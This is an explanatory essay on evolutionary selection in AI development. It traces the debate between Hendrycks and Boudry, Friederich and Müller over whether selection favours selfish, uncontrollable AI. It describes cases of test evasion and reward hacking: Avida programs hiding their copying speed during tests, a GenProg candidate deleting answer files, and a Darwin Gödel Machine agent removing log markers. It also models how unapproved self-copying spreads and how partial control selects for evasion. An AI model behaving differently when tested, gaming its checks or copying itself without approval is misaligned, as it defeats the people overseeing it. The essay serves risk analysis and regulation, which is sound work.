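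## When selection starts to favour copying over usefulness

Unlike agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, programs in Avida can copy themselves. To keep a trait out of an Avida population, experimenters have to find and delete every program that has it, because any they miss will keep multiplying. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's designers, once needed three attempts to do this.

### Programs that stopped copying during a test

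Ofria was studying how programs adapt to high mutation rates, and he wanted to exclude the faster copying that programs gain by performing rewarded tasks. Joel Lehman and colleagues tell the story in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers in artificial evolution.

Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, ran the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. This should have kept copying rates from ever rising, but after staying level for a while, they began to climb.

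Ofria discovered that he had used the same inputs in every test. The programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they appeared not to reproduce in the test, but they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had in the main population.

He then used the same random mix of inputs in the test that programs received in the main population. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because programs had begun to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. Suppose a program performs a task with probability $q$. It looks slow enough to survive the test with probability $1-q$, and later gets a share $q$ of the benefit. In this simple model its expected benefit is proportional to $q(1-q)$, which is largest when it performs the task half the time.

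Ofria's third attempt worked. He tracked copying rates along each lineage and had the system eliminate, in real time, any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The filter deleted programs that copied quickly in the test, so fast copiers that appeared slow there survived and multiplied, without any intent to deceive. Without the filter, a program that stopped copying whenever it met certain inputs would only have lost time. Ofria's attempt at control made this trait an advantage. He could correct his mistake because Avida let him monitor and delete every program in the population.

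Evolution can also produce programs that exploit flaws in a test when a designer's software does the copying. The same collection describes GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving them. In one experiment, a candidate program deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which the scoring rule gave it and all its competitors perfect scores. GenProg's users closed such loopholes by changing the scoring rule or forbidding the behaviour, and eventually got working repairs. They could pause evolution while they made these changes because the programs did not copy themselves.

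### How quickly an unapproved copier spreads

Suppose people have to approve every copy in a large population, but one variant in a million also makes some copies that nobody approved. As a result, it leaves 10% more descendants per generation than the others. If $f_t$ is its share of the population after $t$ generations and $s$ is its advantage, then

$$\frac{f_t}{1-f_t} = \frac{f_0}{1-f_0}\,(1+s)^t$$

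The variant reaches half the population when the left side equals 1. With $f_0$ at one in a million and $s$ at 0.1, this takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 999{,}999}{\ln 1.1} \approx 145 \text{ generations}$$

If no variant can make a copy without approval, $s$ is zero and the variant never spreads.

A variant's initial rarity offers little protection against it. A variant that starts at one in a billion needs about 217 generations to reach 50%, only half again as many as one that starts at one in a million. Rare variants are also hard to spot early on. The one that starts at one in a million remains below one in a thousand for the first 72 generations, half the time it takes to reach 50%.

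Partial control delays the variant but has a side effect. Suppose the variant attempts 0.1 unapproved copies per generation and people block a fraction $c$ of them. Its advantage is then

$$s = 0.1\,(1-c)$$

Blocking 90% of the attempts reduces the advantage to 1% and lengthens the spread from 145 generations to about 1,390. But if a mutation makes some copies harder to detect, so that people block only 80% of their attempts, these mutants have a 2% advantage and outgrow the rest. Being harder to detect would make no difference if nobody blocked anything. The blocking therefore slows the spread but also selects for whatever evades it, as Ofria's test did.

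The calculation leaves out chance. A single new variant with a 10% advantage will usually die out in its first few generations. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the variant's lineage has about an 18% chance of surviving, though new mutations can provide further chances. The calculation also assumes that nobody notices and changes the rules. How realistic this is depends on the length of a generation. If a generation lasts a day, 145 of them take less than five months, but if it lasts six months, they take more than 70 years.

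### The argument that selection favours selfish AI

Researchers disagree about whether anything like this will happen to the AI systems that companies build. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case that it will in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, heredity and differences in reproductive success. He argues that AI systems should meet all three, because there will be many different ones, some will do better than others, and developers will keep and copy features of the more successful ones.

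Hendrycks (2024) gives the rest of the argument in a set of teaching slides. He argues that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. He concludes that future AI agents will have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks and two co-authors, 2023) uses "selfish" broadly, for traits that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, a system behaves selfishly if it helps people build successors that are more intelligent but harder to understand, even if it doesn't want anything.

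Hendrycks expects competition to drive the process, as companies and governments adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals and hand over more and more decisions to these agents. Animals evolve altruism when it benefits their relatives or when others return the favour, but he doubts that these conditions would hold between people and much more capable AI systems.

### Breeding and blind selection

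In the main reply, *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that the conditions are minimal and that very different processes can meet them.

Boudry and Friederich describe the differences using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, which places each evolving population along several dimensions, such as how accurately it copies and how smooth its fitness landscape is. Populations at one end are textbook cases of Darwinian evolution, and others are marginal. They think AI development is closer to the marginal end. In a textbook case, variation comes from small random mutations and offspring inherit only from their parents, whereas AI developers redesign whole systems at once and borrow ideas from their competitors. Most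 importantly, people with some foresight choose which AI systems to keep.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, yet many breeds have become meek and obedient because breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. Hendrycks's argument therefore uses "natural selection" in two senses. AI development counts as natural selection if the term includes breeding, but selection tends to produce selfishness when nobody directs it.

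This is a good objection to the claim that selfishness follows from Lewontin's conditions alone. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that it doesn't show that AI systems bred by people will be safe. People breed some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI weapons in the same way while keeping full control of their reproduction.

Boudry and Friederich also have to explain why competition won't lead companies to breed something nobody wants. They point to aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer in competitive industries. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, and regulators and courts punish carelessness. They concede that AI has a much wider range of uses and that its inner workings are harder to understand. Their examples show that competition can reward safety, but customers can't avoid a danger they don't know about, and an AI system's failures may be harder to see than a crash.

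Another objection is that an AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They know of no compelling reason to expect deception to build up over many generations without designers successfully selecting against it, as a Darwinian explanation would require.

Ofria's programs undermine the first part of this reply, because they evolved to behave differently in a test although they had no motives to hide. They also count somewhat against the second part, since the trait built up before Ofria noticed it and copying rates kept rising after his first correction. But Avida's programs copied themselves, so faster copying was an advantage from the start. An AI system that only people can copy would not have the same advantage. The episode therefore supports Boudry and Friederich's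 view that control of reproduction matters a great deal.

Their disagreement with Hendrycks is conditional. They would expect AI systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off if those systems went feral and competed for survival over many generations. They add that AI systems that directed their own development might not evolve blindly either, because such systems could plan their successors as human designers do. But planning would not end selection. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, points out that a form of evolution may emerge when AI systems design other AI systems, with later systems shaped by how successfully earlier ones designed and spread their descendants.

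### Imperfect control and breeding for intelligence

In April 2026, evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels took up the argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios closely matches Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domestication and going feral. Müller and his colleagues agree that ecosystem scenarios are more dangerous, but they also think a breeder scenario can turn into an ecosystem scenario.

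One reason is that control is rarely perfect. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, and pesticides select for resistant pests. Müller and colleagues expect attempts to control evolving AI to similarly select for ways around the controls, unless the controls are completely effective. This is the side effect of partial blocking in the calculation above. It applies only once some variants can make copies that people fail to stop, so it is a reason to prevent the first escape but doesn't show that one is likely.

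Müller and colleagues' other reason is that AI developers select for cognitive ability, which will close "the very gap that enables human control". A more capable system might be better at deceiving its developers or copying itself without their permission. Farmers, by contrast, have selected cows for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait makes a cow or a maize plant better at escaping.

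They don't think this requires human-level intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement about the paper, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. *Robot Evolution* (2021) similarly argues that physical robots with the intelligence of an animal could do serious harm, especially if they worked together as ants and wasps do. Evolving AI could also change much faster than animals, since a system could pass on what it had learned and improve its offspring by design.

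Müller and colleagues suggest that the result could be a new "major transition" in evolution. Packard and colleagues explain that in such a transition, reproducing entities combine into larger wholes that themselves reproduce and evolve. Major transitions can lead to many further adaptations, so one involving AI might greatly increase the novelty that evolution produces while reducing human control. Even without such a transition, a simple program that kept copying itself could use up resources that people need.

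### Selecting for one trait and changing another

The argument about breeding for intelligence relies on what biologists call correlated traits. If two traits have a common cause, selecting for one also changes the other. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (October 2026), Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues showed this happening in a population of 20 AI agents that answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers. The agents all used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the text that tells the model how to behave.

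Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but it paid one unit for each token it produced (a token is a short piece of text). When an agent went bankrupt, the system replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. A third set of runs had no money, and the system removed two agents at random each round. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds:

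| Version | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random removal | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Agents that were charged for tokens evolved to use fewer of them and became much less accurate. The rules didn't reward wrong answers, but the model is more accurate when it writes out its working, which takes more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The prompts that evolved under the charge included instructions such as "You are a silent calculator".

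The agents could not have planned this. They had no memory, received no feedback, and were never told how they were paid or that they could go bankrupt. The model that rewrote the prompts was not given the rules either. Comparing against random removal controlled for any general tendency in the rewriting. If there was one, it was towards longer and more accurate answers, so selection had to work against it.

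The payment rules explain why selection was so strong. The average agent in the first market was right 37% of the time, but needed to be right 80% of the time to break even, so it lost about 215 units per round. In the second, an agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units per round. Even the final population was losing about 60 on average, so agents that spent less still had an advantage when the experiment ended. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

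Pilgrim and colleagues say that the agents behaved in a way that resembles what Hendrycks calls selfish, because the agents saved tokens and gave useless answers. But they acknowledge that their design is close to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. The researchers wrote the payment rules, and their program made every copy. Boudry and Friederich could fairly describe the experiment as breeding with a badly chosen criterion. A real customer who checked the answers would stop paying for them, although the researchers note that people often can't or don't check an AI system's work.

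The experiment therefore supports one step in Müller and colleagues' argument, that selecting AI systems for one trait can unintentionally change another. It doesn't show that intelligence and controllability are linked in this way. Testing that would require selecting agents for ability alone over many generations and measuring how well they obeyed restrictions, with a comparison group in which survival was random.

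### Is it still breeding when anyone can select?

Boudry first answered Müller and colleagues in May 2026, in the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He develops his objections in a longer online essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, where he disputes their claim that some current systems are moving closer to an ecosystem scenario. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Boudry replies that people wrote the benchmarks that determine which agents reproduce, and he is right about this system.

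Müller and colleagues give a better example, open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and copy. They say selection on these models looks more like ecology than farming, because one company may select for obedience, but other people can then select the same model for its ability to hold attention, get past filters or attack computers.

Boudry argues that selection by many different people still counts as breeding. Medieval farmers and dog owners had no central plan, and their different preferences produced many kinds of crops and dogs. He thinks people with different preferences are similarly unlikely to converge on one selfish type of AI. If a criminal breeds a model for attacks, the harm comes from the criminal's intentions and not from blind evolution.

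This answers the claim that decentralised selection has to produce selfishness, but it should do little to reassure anyone worried about control, because an AI system can harm people whether or not someone bred it to. The distinction does affect how the copying can be stopped. If people make all the copies, stopping those people is enough, although this may be hard when there are thousands of them. If the systems copy themselves, arresting the criminal who bred them won't stop the copying.

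Boudry also rejects the link between intelligence and loss of control. Developers have selected chess programs for better play for decades, and programs that easily beat every human are no harder to control than the early ones. He thinks a drive to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess programs show that a system can become extremely good at something without seeking power. However, they are a poor guide to systems that can write and run code, because they only choose moves on a board, and greater skill gives them no way to copy themselves or mislead their developers.

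### Testing and deception

In July 2026, the *Proceedings* published a short comment by Boudry and a reply by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. *Reply to Boudry* emphasises that people will have to judge complex AI systems "phenotypically", by their behaviour, because they won't understand how the systems work internally. Behavioural tests can easily miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without failing once, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as roughly $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, testers would need about three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, which was Ofria's difficulty.

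In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is probably true but doesn't think it is new. Until recently, all breeders worked this way. People bred dogs for thousands of years by keeping those whose behaviour they liked, without knowing anything about genes. This shows that breeding by behaviour can work well, but it is less reassuring about rare failures. One dangerous dog can hurt only the people around it, while a developer may run millions of copies of the same AI system.

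The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that current language models already deceive, and that this could give them leverage over people. Boudry thinks that these models only appear to deceive. They have learned from human writing, so they produce deceptive text in situations where a person might lie, much as they can write a love letter without being in love. He argues that real deception serves the deceiver's interests, which in biology come from how a behaviour affects reproduction, and that a deployed model's success at deceiving people has no effect on its future copies.

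His condition is useful because we can check whether a system meets it, and some do. The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed markers from its log got a perfect score and became a more likely parent. In Avida, programs that concealed their speed left more descendants. Neither case involved a commercial model, but both show that selection can favour deception without any intention to deceive.

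Boudry expects selection to work against deception in practice, because AI companies retrain models that behave badly. Retraining would reduce the deception that companies detect, but if their tests miss some of it, they could also select for models whose deception is harder to detect. Which effect is larger depends on how often the tests miss deception, and neither side in the exchange gives a figure for that.

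### If some systems escaped

Boudry finds it plausible that AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them, and he accepts that they would be very hard to eliminate. But he expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently, as with computer viruses. Defenders have kept up with malicious software for decades, parasites seldom wipe out their hosts, and people could use well-behaved AI systems to hunt down the feral ones.

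Computer viruses are weaker evidence than he suggests. Boudry and Friederich themselves list most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, because they copy themselves without mutating. People write the new versions. Decades of experience with viruses are therefore a poor guide to programs that evolve new defences themselves. The comparison with parasites is weak for a different reason. Many parasites need living hosts and die out if they kill them all, but a self-copying program would need computers and electricity, and would need people only for as long as people kept these running.

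Müller and colleagues wrote that the world might be approaching a "Wuhan moment", which started a further argument about how near the danger is. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled AI from the start. The reply was that the comparison concerned regulation, because people knew how new animal diseases could reach humans and could have restricted the routes in advance. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes.

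The more important difference is that an AI system may not need a long evolutionary history to start copying itself. A virus had to evolve its copying machinery, but a language model can get the necessary skills from training. AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, and in October 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned that small models may be months away from being able to do so on small devices, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Müller and colleagues accept that this kind of self-copying is not a result of evolution, but they are concerned that it could allow evolution to begin.

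They argue for immediate regulation on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm. Opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution, and opposition to genetically modified rice left children without a source of vitamin A. This is a reasonable argument against restricting AI in general. It is much weaker against a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which would sacrifice few obvious benefits and which Boudry himself supports. Müller and colleagues go further and want people to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

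### Measuring how close a system is

Agreement that nobody should release self-replicating agents leaves open which systems count. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing five properties of the whole system around a model:

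- whether it can replicate or start new instances of itself
- whether changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
- whether it has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting or merging
- whether something selects among the variants, for example a benchmark, a market or the need to avoid removal
- whether it has access to the outside world, through the internet, cloud computers or robots

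The middle three are close to Lewontin's conditions, and many ordinary research systems would have them. The Darwin Gödel Machine has all three and differs from a feral system mainly in the other two, because the researchers' program starts every agent and runs it in isolation. Pilgrim and colleagues' market would get a similar result. An assessment based only on whether a system evolves would put these experiments in the same category as a program spreading across the internet.

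Rana and Singh also want developers to record each system's lineage and to be able to identify and revoke every variant. Ofria's successful correction used a lineage record similarly. But such records work only for copies made through the official process, so they would not include the offspring of an agent that copied itself elsewhere.

Two of Rana and Singh's six proposed thresholds prohibit a system from deploying itself unsupervised or acquiring cloud computers on its own. The other four require measures such as running agents in isolation and carrying out shutdown tests specified in advance. These rules are easier to check than a general standard of "human control", but they don't yet set numerical limits. For example, Rana and Singh don't say how often an agent would have to succeed at copying itself without approval in testing before a regulator should intervene. A variant with even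 a small advantage can eventually take over a population, which suggests a strict limit for systems with outside access.

### Which features give agents control of copying

An open-ended system becomes much harder to stop if its agents can make copies that nobody approved. The features that researchers have proposed for open-ended evolution differ in whether they provide this ability:

| Feature | What it adds to novelty | Does it hand copying to the agents? |
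|---|---|---|
| Self-reproduction | Lets the copying process evolve and gave more varied routes to solutions in the polynomial soup, but programs there solved fewer tasks | Yes |
| Minimal criterion | Stops a required ability from decaying; lenient criteria allow more variety than strict ones | No. In Chromaria, the system copies whatever qualifies |
| Ecological interaction | Keeps the fitness landscape changing, and produced lasting evolutionary activity in Geb | Not necessarily. Outside code does the copying in Geb and in the Core War experiments |
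| No fixed objective | Helps a search avoid dead ends, as in the hard maze | No. The designer's program does the copying in novelty search and POET |

Self-reproduction is the only one of the four that, by definition, leaves copying to the evolving individuals. The evidence that it helps novelty is among the weakest, but nobody has tested it in a world where novelty could continue for long.

Ecological interaction is harder to classify because making copies is separate from determining which variants get copied. When two of Geb's agents mate, the program creates a newborn without needing human approval. A variant can therefore spread because it is good at mating and killing, whether or not it is useful to Channon. This is selection for replication, even though the agents don't copy themselves. But the copies exist only inside Geb's small grid, and Channon can end them all by stopping the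 program.

When an experimenter breeds bacteria for a task, the experimenter selects but the bacteria copy themselves. If some escape the laboratory, they keep copying and the experimenter's preferences no longer matter, so for containing an escape, who can copy matters more than who selects. The terms "breeder" and "ecosystem" each describe both who selects and who copies, so neither quite fits Geb or the bacteria.

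People may also give AI systems control over their own copying for reasons unrelated to novelty. Müller and colleagues list self-deploying agents among current trends in AI. A company might let an agent start new instances of itself to save its staff work, even if the agent only does routine tasks. If the instances could pass on changes to their instructions and start further instances without approval, selection for replication could begin in a system that nobody designed to evolve.
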